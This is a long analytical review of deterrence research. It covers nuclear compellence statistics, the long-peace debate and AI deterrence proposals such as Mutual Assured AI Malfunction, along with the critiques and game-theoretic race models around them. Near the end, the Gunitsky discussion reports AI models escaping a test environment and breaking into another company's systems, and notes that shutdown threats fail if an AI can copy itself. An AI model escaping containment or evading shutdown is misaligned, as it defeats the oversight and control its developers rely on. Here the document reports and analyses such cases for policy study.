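Threats meant to compel an act are easier to study than deterrent ones, because the analyst can see whether the target did what the challenger demanded. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) examines 210 such threats from 1918 to 2001, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for the rest. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but there was still no evidence that nuclear weapons helped. In 1968, for example, the United States could not compel North Korea to release the crew of a captured spy ship, the *Pueblo*.

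*Standoffs* explains this by arguing that nuclear weapons are good for destroying things, while most demands are for things the challenger wants intact, such as territory or hostages. In the basic inequality, C is huge but q is close to zero, because few people believe a state would launch a nuclear attack when its own survival is not at stake.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, used a different data set and reached the opposite conclusion. Kroenig argues that a state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a greater risk of one, and its opponent gives way first. In a later version of the analysis, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the state with the larger arsenal was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

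Each side has attacked the other's data. The significant results in Sechser's data set favour states with weaker nuclear and conventional forces, and Kroenig took this as a sign that the coding was wrong. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that about 85% of the entries in the crisis data Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. For example, those data record a win for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union in 1964, when Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages from Congolese rebels, although the Soviet Union had only denounced the operation.

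The objection about coding seems more damaging, because it concerns what the cases are. Kroenig's 52 pairs of opponents also come from only 20 crises, so a single confrontation can count several times, much as the world wars did in Wallace's arms-race study. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data have a milder form of this problem. The failed 1998 demand that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo appears three times, once each for the United States, Britain and France. Sechser and Fuhrmann's results barely changed when they kept only the main challenger in each episode.

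Selection could still hide an effect. If nuclear-armed states make bolder demands, they will fail more often even if their weapons help. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for this and found that 51% of nuclear-armed challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, the issues states usually care about most, compared with 72% of other challengers' demands. This is evidence against bolder demands, but it doesn't measure how much each challenger asked for. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and each succeeds half the time. The strong states gain three times as much on average despite having the same success rate.

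Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both camps have mostly studied the wrong threats, since few threats by nuclear-armed states are nuclear threats. They found ten nuclear threats to compel since 1945 and judged three of them plausible successes: against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962 and against China in 1969. They expect the size of the arsenals to matter mainly when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan, because a target that saw the danger coming and stayed in the crisis had already taken the arsenals into account. This applies Fearon's argument to nuclear weapons. It is persuasive, but ten cases with three successes are too few to test it statistically.

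### Is the long peace just luck?

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, and many people credit nuclear deterrence. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a test, first published in 2018, of whether the decades since the Second World War were unusually peaceful. The test builds on another of Richardson's ideas, that wars break out at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a fixed pattern, with many small wars and a few very large ones.

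Clauset analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classed the largest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as "large". A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, when there were five.

To see whether chance could explain the change, Clauset kept the starting dates of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. He repeated this many times. The simulations included no change in 1945, yet 62% of them contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. The post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before statisticians could rule out chance by the usual standard.

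The simulated calm could fall anywhere in the 181 years, but believers in nuclear deterrence have a particular starting date in mind. As a rough calculation for a fixed 64-year period, about 34 wars would begin at the average rate. If each has a one-in-four chance of being large, the probability of five or fewer large ones is about 11%. That is more suggestive than 62%, but well short of proof that deterrence worked.

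Other statisticians agree with Clauset. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports no clear trend in how warlike people are, and that a few decades of relative peace are not statistically significant when large wars are so far apart. Clauset adds that the test has little power because there have been so few large wars, so it can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one.

The test is also rather broad for judging deterrence theory, because it covers wars between any two states. The Iran–Iraq War counts against the long peace even though neither country had nuclear weapons, and a rise in wars elsewhere could hide a real decline among the nuclear powers. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset says that a model with information on who fought, where and why might give an answer in less than another century.

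### What the archives changed

Documents and interviews can reveal what leaders believed, but statistics on wars cannot. Fearon's account of 1914 relies on a diary kept by an assistant to the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg. For the Cold War, scholars had to wait for Soviet officials to talk.

In October 1962, American officials prepared to invade Cuba in case the Soviet Union refused to remove its missiles from the island. They largely assumed that the invaders would face conventional weapons. At a conference in Havana in 1992, Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who had helped plan the deployment, disclosed that the Soviet forces had also had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they could have used against a landing.

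The Soviet tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba can't have deterred President Kennedy from invading in 1962 if he didn't know about them. But a researcher who knew only that the warheads were there, and that no invasion came, might have counted this as a success for deterrence. The Soviet force in Cuba was also far larger than the Americans believed. Had Kennedy ordered the invasion, American troops could have faced nuclear weapons that nobody had used to deter them.

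Leaders' beliefs about the overall nuclear balance were unreliable too. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, used American and Soviet archives and interviews to study how leaders judged who was ahead. They often had poor information about the other side's forces and considered many things besides the number of warheads. Their judgements were inconsistent and subjective, and differed between the two sides. When Logan repeated two prominent statistical studies with different measures of the balance, the results changed. This weakens any conclusion that rests on counting warheads, whichever side of the coercion debate it favours.

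Archives may contain minutes of a meeting at which a government considered an attack and dropped the idea. They are less useful for studying general deterrence, where a government never considers attacking because everybody knows it would be suicidal, so there is no discussion to record. Researchers can assign threats at random in survey experiments, such as the one on automated nuclear threats that *Credible Threats* (Lewis, 2026) describes, but the respondents' answers don't put their countries at risk.

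### What 77 years without nuclear war can prove

Scholars have tested deterrence theory most directly on crises already under way. In these crises, defenders who can deny the attacker a quick victory seem to fare better. Huth and his colleagues found this repeatedly, though other scholars dispute the coding of the data. Scholars have also tested whether nuclear weapons help states compel others, and have found little evidence that they do.

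The central claim, that fear of retaliation keeps nuclear-armed states from attacking each other, is consistent with events but has not been tested comparably. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union acquired its own in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for the following 77 years would have been 46% (0.99^77). With a yearly risk of 0.1%, it would have been 93%. The record since 1949 is only about twice as likely under the lower risk, so it barely helps to tell the two apart. Over the next century, however, the higher risk would mean a 63% chance of nuclear war and the lower one about 10%.

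If the yearly risk was low, deterrence may not be the reason. *Nuclear Shibboleths* sets out the main rival explanation, that moral constraints have kept leaders from using nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller's points about distance and the cost of conventional war also apply. Luck may have helped too, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false.

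The timing doesn't establish that deterrence kept the peace either. If mutual assured destruction began in 1968, the superpowers had already avoided war for almost two decades without it, including the years when Wohlstetter thought American bombers were dangerously exposed. Perhaps even a doubtful chance of retaliation deterred them, or perhaps neither side wanted to attack, in which case G was small and almost any threat would have seemed to work.

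## Does AI have a deterrence theory of its own?

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that AI badly needs a book as broad as Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* and still lacks one. In that book, published in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, Kissinger mainly argued that threats of all-out nuclear war lack credibility. His remedy, limited nuclear war, never persuaded academic theorists, but NATO came to rely on it in its plans for defending Europe.

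Niall Ferguson, a historian and Kissinger's biographer, compares the present to the years between August 1945 and August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. The American company Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that found serious flaws in some of the world's most widely used software, and Ferguson expected China to need at least six months to match it. On this view, Xi Jinping has reason to act before the gap becomes dangerous, most likely by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and with it the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson wants détente, with an arms control agreement on AI and limits on the spread of models as powerful as Mythos. But his proposal leaves open what would keep either side from attacking during the talks.

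In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a deterrence theory for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Ferguson does not discuss MAIM, though it was already fifteen months old when he wrote.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that no great power would sit still while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. It would sabotage the rival's project first. A rival that expected this would not make the attempt. For that to work, five things have to be true:

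1. Governments see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival.
2. They can detect the bid in time.
3. They can disable it.
4. The rival believes they would.
5. The rival therefore holds back.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems engineer their own successors, rather than research in which AI assists people. The threatened sabotage could range from covert interference to open military attack, and most of it is denial rather than punishment.

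Despite its name, MAIM is quite unlike mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state attacks a project that has not yet harmed anyone, rather than retaliating after an attack. This makes the attack preventive, although Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemptive. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation.

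MAIM's supporters don't think the threat of sabotage would be stable on its own, so they recommend several other measures. They want governments to set out a ladder of sabotage in which mild steps serve as warnings of worse ones, tie their threats to concrete security interests, and hold talks to clarify red lines. They also want governments to avoid protecting their own AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation, and to accept outside checks, such as verification of where AI hardware is and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. The ladder addresses a problem much like Kissinger's, because it gives a government options between doing nothing and going to war.

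### Is survival at stake?

Hendrycks and Khoja give two reasons for a government to fear a rival's superintelligence. If only one state had superhuman AI scientists and engineers, it might invent weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, and nobody could rely on its promise not to use them. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

The first reason applies only if there is a large gap between the leader and everyone else. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that there will be one. They note that China was only about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and that it could probably have stolen an American model if it wanted one. Countries could also protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate against an opponent with better AI.

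Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, could turn a short lead into a long one. If automation made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old speed. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to come much more gradually, through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields long before others. He thinks its full effect will take years because people must still test discoveries and manufacture products. Nobody has yet observed the whole process, so its speed remains in dispute.

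Deterrence depends more on what leaders believe about that speed than on the actual speed. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model. There have been signs of greater alarm since then. Ferguson quotes Chen Yixin, China's state security chief, calling for work to prevent "potential risks from frontier technologies", and Chen wrote in September 2026 that American AI endangers Chinese infrastructure. He did not come close to claiming in either statement that an American superintelligence would end China's independence.

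If leaders don't accept that premise, they have no reason to sabotage anyone or to expect sabotage. MAIM therefore works only among governments that already believe much of it, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that few yet do. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies need little excuse to watch a rival's AI projects, that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on them, and that analysts in both countries understand the stakes. Their reply gives good reason to think that a president would have the option of sabotage, but less reason to think that the president would take it.

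### Knowing when to act

*Refining MAIM* applies a checklist of seven conditions for deterrence, drawing on earlier work by Mazarr. It must be impossible to commit the unwanted act without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. That state must have both the capability and the will to respond. The response must cost more than the act would gain, and the target must care about costs and benefits. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds the biggest problem in the red line. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours stopping the development of advanced AI well before superintelligence.)

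It is hard to draw a line at a recursion because AI research becomes automated by degrees. A state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after its main training is over. They may therefore be unsure whether a system has crossed the line, and foreign spies are likely to be less sure.

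Suppose that there are 200 large AI projects, that 10 of them are real bids for superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency judges each project correctly 90% of the time. It would flag 9 of the 10 real bids, but also 19 of the 190 ordinary projects. About two in three alarms would be false, and each might lead to an attack on another great power. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had this sort of mistake in mind when they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's commentary on MAIM.

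Supporters would use inspections to reduce the error rate. According to the original proposal, the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state needs inspections to detect a violation, and it can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it can't detect. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as other industries, but that looks more like blackmail than deterrence.

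Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, which is that states can start with espionage and add inspections later. They argue that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to find out what they are doing. This may be true for now, but it means that MAIM depends on security staying lax. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* concludes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of security for AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

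The other difficulty is time, since some critics fear that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney notes that MAIM needs progress at an intermediate speed, because if progress is too fast, the rival notices too late, and if it is too slow, nobody gains a decisive lead worth sabotaging.

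MAIM's defenders also deny that deterrence requires an exact red line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and laws that require people to be "reasonable" still affect how they behave. Delaney adds that Russia is somewhat deterred even though it doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. These are fair examples of uncertainty about the response, but in the NATO case both sides can usually tell where the aircraft is, while with AI they may also disagree about what has happened.

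MIRI would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to observe, and a violation would leave more time to react. But such a line would block a great deal of useful AI along with the dangerous kind. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines might become necessary, but they want to deter a particular use of AI, while MIRI wants to stop anyone from developing advanced AI.

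### Stopping a project or slowing it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that modern AI development is easy to disrupt because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings and depends on fragile supply chains. Protecting all of this would take years and divert money from research.

MIRI thinks sabotage would do little more than cause delay, because developers can restore earlier copies of their models and hardware is spread across many places and owners. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop them. MIRI admits that the sample is limited. Mazarr argues similarly that in an open attack without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory.

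Delay might be enough, however, if the aim is to prevent a lead. A rival that is six months behind needs to delay the leader by only six months to catch up. One of MAIM's defenders, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, says that a state is endangered by the gap in capabilities, not by its rival's absolute level, and so counts even the theft of a model as a kind of sabotage. This is a better version of MAIM than one in which a single act of sabotage ends a project permanently. But the victim can retaliate in kind, and if both projects lose six months, the leader is as far ahead as before. This is roughly what happened in MIRI's exercises.

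The follower would also have to keep attacking a target that was learning to protect itself. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as the United States and China could.

### Who deters the saboteur?

Wildeford and Delaney's strongest objection is that a state could deter the sabotage itself. In its 2018 review of nuclear policy, the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government planning to disable American data centres would have to consider that risk. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is closely tied to the rest of the economy and to the armed forces, so an attack could look more aggressive than the attacker intended.

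Hendrycks and Khoja's reply makes this problem worse for MAIM. They use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can work, and point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. If the threat protects the grid, it may well protect data centres too, and the United States could then race ahead under the protection of its nuclear weapons. For MAIM to work, China must be more afraid of an American superintelligence than of American retaliation, and American leaders must know this.

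Wildeford and Delaney also observe that most people consider training an AI model normal and firing missiles at a data centre outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the RAND commentary's description of MAIM as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance. They may be right that norms can shift, and leaders who think sabotage is self-defence will be readier to order it. But unless the target also sees it as self-defence, it will respond as it would to any other attack.

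Another dispute is whether the target must know who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution among the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't need it, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is. That makes sense for denial, because a company whose training runs keep failing has less reason to start another. It makes much less sense for the escalation ladder, where each step is supposed to communicate growing alarm. The target can't learn from an anonymous failure who objects or what would satisfy them, and it may mistake the failure for a software fault.

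### What a state gains by holding back

A state might still race even if its rivals could detect its programme, sabotage it and credibly threaten to do so. Rehman and colleagues argued that halting a programme is about as bad for a state as having it destroyed, since the state loses the programme either way.

The basic inequality shows how strong this objection is. Let G be the value of winning the race, K the cost of the project, and p the overall chance that a rival attacks it and succeeds. A state that races gains G with probability 1 − p and loses K with probability p. If holding back costs nothing, the state does so when

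p > G/(G + K)

With G = 190 and K = 10, holding back is better than racing only if p is above 95%. If the prize doubles, the threshold rises to about 97%. On RAND's assumption, a state that holds back also loses K, so racing is better at any p below 100%. Even if sabotage succeeds 99 times in 100, a state that races loses 8 on average, while one that holds back loses 10.

RAND's assumption is too strong for MAIM as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it. A state that avoids a recursion can use its data centres for other AI work instead of risking their loss in an attack. A government that has not yet built anything saves the whole cost by holding back. Still, K is small if the prize is anything like world domination, and MIRI concludes that denial alone won't be enough, so the saboteur would have to threaten punishment too. If a successful attack brought an extra loss of 200, the required p on RAND's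 assumption would fall from 100% to 50%, but that loss would have to come from strikes on other valuable targets or from a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined racer would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and by refusing to negotiate it would reveal its intentions. They add that, in practice, no state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected the response they describe. The first claim is easier to defend, but in making it they concede that deterrence may fail. Treating a racer's refusal as proof of hostile intent could also bring war closer through the security dilemma, since a state may harden its data centres simply because it fears sabotage.

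Restraint appeals to a state only if its rival holds back too. A state that stops while its rival continues in secret has given up the race, so a threat to make it stop must come with a believable promise that the threatening state will also stop. Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also agree to limit its own. Verifying that agreement would be difficult for the same reasons that a bid to win the race is hard to detect. Researchers have used formal models of AI races to study when such restraint can last.

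Critics at RAND think MAIM would leave both sides watching each other with near paranoia. A state that reached superintelligence before being sabotaged might also be able to prevent the sabotage, which gives it a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but blame the race to superintelligence, which would create it with or without MAIM. Their argument is right about poor intelligence on rivals and sudden breakthroughs, but less convincing about the threats themselves, because a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a recursion will find it harder to do nothing after an ambiguous report.

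Two RAND proposals would do nearly the opposite. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep up its own progress, improve its intelligence gathering, and disperse and protect its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to discourage conflict during the transition.

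The choice between these strategies and MAIM depends partly on whether data centres are more like cities or missiles. Under mutual assured destruction, each side protects its missiles but leaves its cities vulnerable as a guarantee of good behaviour. MAIM treats data centres like cities. Mazarr treats them more like missiles, which are safest for everyone when nobody can destroy them in a first strike. Protecting data centres looks sensible if AI advances as gradually as he expects. But if a recursion could produce a decisive advantage within months, a well-protected data centre is what a rival would fear most.

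### The dispute over nuclear analogies

Much of the argument about MAIM is over whether AI should be compared with nuclear weapons at all. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison throughout American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

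Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the power of individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually contribute to harm on a huge scale. But the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it, and nothing in the nuclear world is equivalent to giving the public a powerful system that anyone can improve.

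The comparison may also be wrong about what the rivals are competing for. Another argument against a finish line, published in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, is that new weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them and AI will spread even faster. NIPP, a defence think tank, agrees with Scharre that AI is a general-purpose technology, and objects to treating it as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and limit. Ferguson thinks China needs an arms agreement now because it is behind, but NIPP suspects that China would use one to slow everyone else down and catch up. Ferguson notes that the Soviet Union was unwilling to discuss limits until it had caught up.

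Hendrycks and Khoja say they compared MAIM to mutual assured destruction only as a teaching device, and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. This answers some criticism, such as Wildeford and Delaney's. They list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear warning of an attack and weapons that survive one, and find that MAIM has none of them to the same degree. But deterrence by sabotage doesn't need all seven. The reply doesn't answer MIRI's criticism, because MIRI's own seven conditions apply to deterrence of any kind.

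Others doubt that deterrence is the right subject. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) asks what the study of international relations can offer if the danger comes from the AI itself. Gunitsky discusses Nathan Sears's argument that nuclear war, climate catastrophe and AI have made each state's survival depend on what other states do. Sears also warned that treating such dangers as matters of national security can make them worse.

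Gunitsky writes that nuclear deterrence turned every country into collateral, but a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, has no cities or people to hold hostage. Its operators could threaten to shut it down, but that works only if the system expects the punishment and cares about continuing to exist. Someone may also be able to copy it to another computer within moments, which would weaken the threat. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gunitsky sees no obvious way to have deterred them.

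Gunitsky finds a closer parallel in relations between governments and their armies. A government needs an army strong enough to defend it, but such an army is also strong enough to overthrow it. Dictators who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones and divide the command, which makes the army worse at fighting. Restrictions on an AI system likewise make it safer by limiting what it can do.

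None of this refutes MAIM, which is meant to deter governments, not machines, but it does mean that MAIM has little to offer once someone has built a system they can't control. Sears's warning is more troubling, because loss of control threatens every country and ought to be a reason to cooperate, but MAIM makes it another reason for one country to attack another. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson (2026) goes much further than Gunitsky and argues that no conventional strategic framework can contain AI of that kind. If that is so, the search for AI's Kissinger is hopeless. But the claim is about machines that don't exist yet, so it isn't a reason to stop testing theories about the governments that might build them.

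### Predictions and advice

Wildeford and Delaney complained that they couldn't tell whether MAIM was a description of how states will behave or a proposal for how they should. MAIM is both. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the idea to a general audience, expects MAIM to become "the default regime" and then says what the United States must do for it to work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* describes the original proposal as a call to action and "not a theoretical exercise". The defender who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that the paper could have been clearer.

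The two can be separated:

| Part of MAIM | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will see a rival's recursion as a threat to survival | Prediction | A government learns of one and treats it as ordinary competition |
| They will have months in which to respond | Prediction | They find out when it is nearly over |
| Sabotage can prevent a decisive lead | Prediction | Projects recover before the rival catches up |
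| Fear of sabotage will keep states from trying | Prediction | A state expects sabotage and goes ahead |
| Threats will lead to inspections and agreements | Prediction | States respond by hiding and hardening their projects |
| Governments should publish a ladder of escalation, discuss red lines and leave projects vulnerable | Recommendation | These steps make war or an uncontrolled race more likely than the alternatives would |

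Delaney estimates probabilities for a version of the predictions in which the United States leads and China objects. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China will then resort to sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

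Delaney's definition also leaves out the best outcome, in which the threat of sabotage alone keeps the United States from racing, because it counts China's part as fulfilled only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months. His 25% is therefore closer to the chance that sabotage compels the United States to stop than to the chance that fear of sabotage deters it from starting. His 60% for American retreat looks high beside the 20% success rate that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for nuclear-armed states' demands, although they did not count successes that required force.

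Someone could accept all of MAIM's predictions and still reject its advice. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreements. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States. Observing how states behave cannot settle the last of these questions.

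The advice is harder to defend if the predictions are wrong. If China would never have attacked American data centres, leaving them exposed has no benefit and makes them easier targets for thieves and terrorists. Delaney also lists encouraging China to worry more about American AI among the policies that would support MAIM, but in this case doing so would create the danger that MAIM is meant to manage.

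In April 2025 MIRI asked why governments were not already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from restricting exports. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) can answer that no project had come close enough to an intelligence recursion, in which AI autonomously improves AI. Critics can answer that governments don't believe in the danger or are afraid of retaliation. The absence of sabotage will fit both explanations until MAIM's supporters say in advance how far a project must get before they expect a rival to act.

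## Do game-theory models of an AI race predict restraint or a rush?

Some game-theory models of an AI race predict a rush, and others leave room for restraint. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence can threaten to sabotage the project, as in MAIM, or try to finish first. Game theorists have tried to work out when it would do neither. In most of their models, two countries compete, the winner gains a large advantage, and an uncontrolled system could ruin both.

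### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first appeared December 2025) reaches the bleakest conclusion, that even the prospect of a catastrophe that would ruin both states does nothing to slow them down. It adapts models of companies deciding when to launch a risky technology.

The argument is easiest to follow from Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a state is considering a first strike that would cost I to carry out. With probability p the strike disarms the enemy and the attacker gains V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates, which costs the attacker D. If the state waits, it keeps what it has, so waiting is worth zero. (Tan writes p as π.) Striking pays only if pV − (1 − p)D − I is above zero, so V must exceed

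V* = [I + (1 − p)D] / p

The more terrible the retaliation, the bigger the prize has to be. This is the logic of mutual assured destruction.

In the AI version, two states are each able to deploy a superintelligent system. Now p is the chance that the system does what its makers intend, and V is what it is worth if it does. If it fails, both states suffer D, whichever of them deployed it. S is the share of the prize that goes to the state that didn't deploy. The expected payoffs are

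Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

A state is indifferent between leading and following when these are equal. Both contain the term (1 − p)D, so it cancels, leaving

V* = I / [(1 − 2S)p]

Tan expects the winner to take nearly everything, so S is close to zero. With S = 0, I = 1 and D = 100, the thresholds are:

| p | Nuclear first strike | Deploying AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 1.1 |
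| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |

If D rose from 100 to a million, the nuclear thresholds would rise more than 9,000-fold, while the AI thresholds would not change.

The "suicide region" is the range of V in which a state deploys even though it expects a loss. If p is 0.5 and V is 10, the leader expects 5 − 50 − 1 = −46 and the follower expects −50. Each state would therefore rather deploy first, although both would get zero if neither deployed. When S is zero, deployment has a positive expected value only above the nuclear threshold, so the region runs from V = 2 to V = 102 in this example, and a larger D widens it. A version for policymakers, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls mutual destruction "merely a baseline condition" of the race.

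### Why the catastrophe cancels out

This result assumes that nobody can retaliate after a successful deployment. Tan thinks the winner would dominate the loser too completely for that. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues similarly that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but with superintelligence "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." If the loser had a 50% chance of inflicting a loss of 100 on the winner, the AI threshold at p = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 52.

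The other assumption is that a state can't avert the catastrophe by waiting, because its rival will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability r if the first state holds back. Waiting is then worth −r(1 − p)D when S is zero, and the threshold becomes

V* = [I + (1 − r)(1 − p)D] / p

This equals Tan's AI threshold when r is 1 and the nuclear threshold when r is 0. At p = 0.5, a 10% chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12, and a 50% chance raises it to 52. So the two columns of the table differ largely because the nuclear rival is assumed certain to wait and the AI rival certain to move. A nuclear state convinced that its enemy was about to strike would also see little safety in waiting, which is why governments fear surprise attack in a crisis.

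Tan models an AI race already under way and openly treats the rival's acceleration as certain, calling it "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". That may be a fair picture of the last weeks before a deployment, but the model can't show that states will race, because it assumes that one of them will.

The model also leaves out most of the benefit of delay. Tan assumes that the chance of avoiding disaster, p, rises with years of research, t, as p = 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ were 0.1 a year (an invented figure), the chance of disaster would be 61% after five years and 37% after ten, so two states that both waited the extra five years would gain a great deal. The thresholds omit that gain because they compare leading with following at a single moment. Tan leaves it to future work to estimate the value of being able to wait.

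Finally, the cancellation is exact only if both states are equally likely to cause a disaster. A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D = 100, a state that puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40% would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan doesn't dwell on the opposite case, but by the same algebra, a state that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to let the rival go first, and that reason grows with D.

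### Models in which both states can hold back

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of people who want the United States to race, but argue that these premises make racing self-defeating. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. The rival would refrain only in three cases. It might not grasp the stakes, in which case the United States would have nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, though one that large would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could win, but it would then have to be so close behind that neither side had time for safety. Even a state that avoided war could lose control of the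 system, or its government could fall to the few people who ran it.

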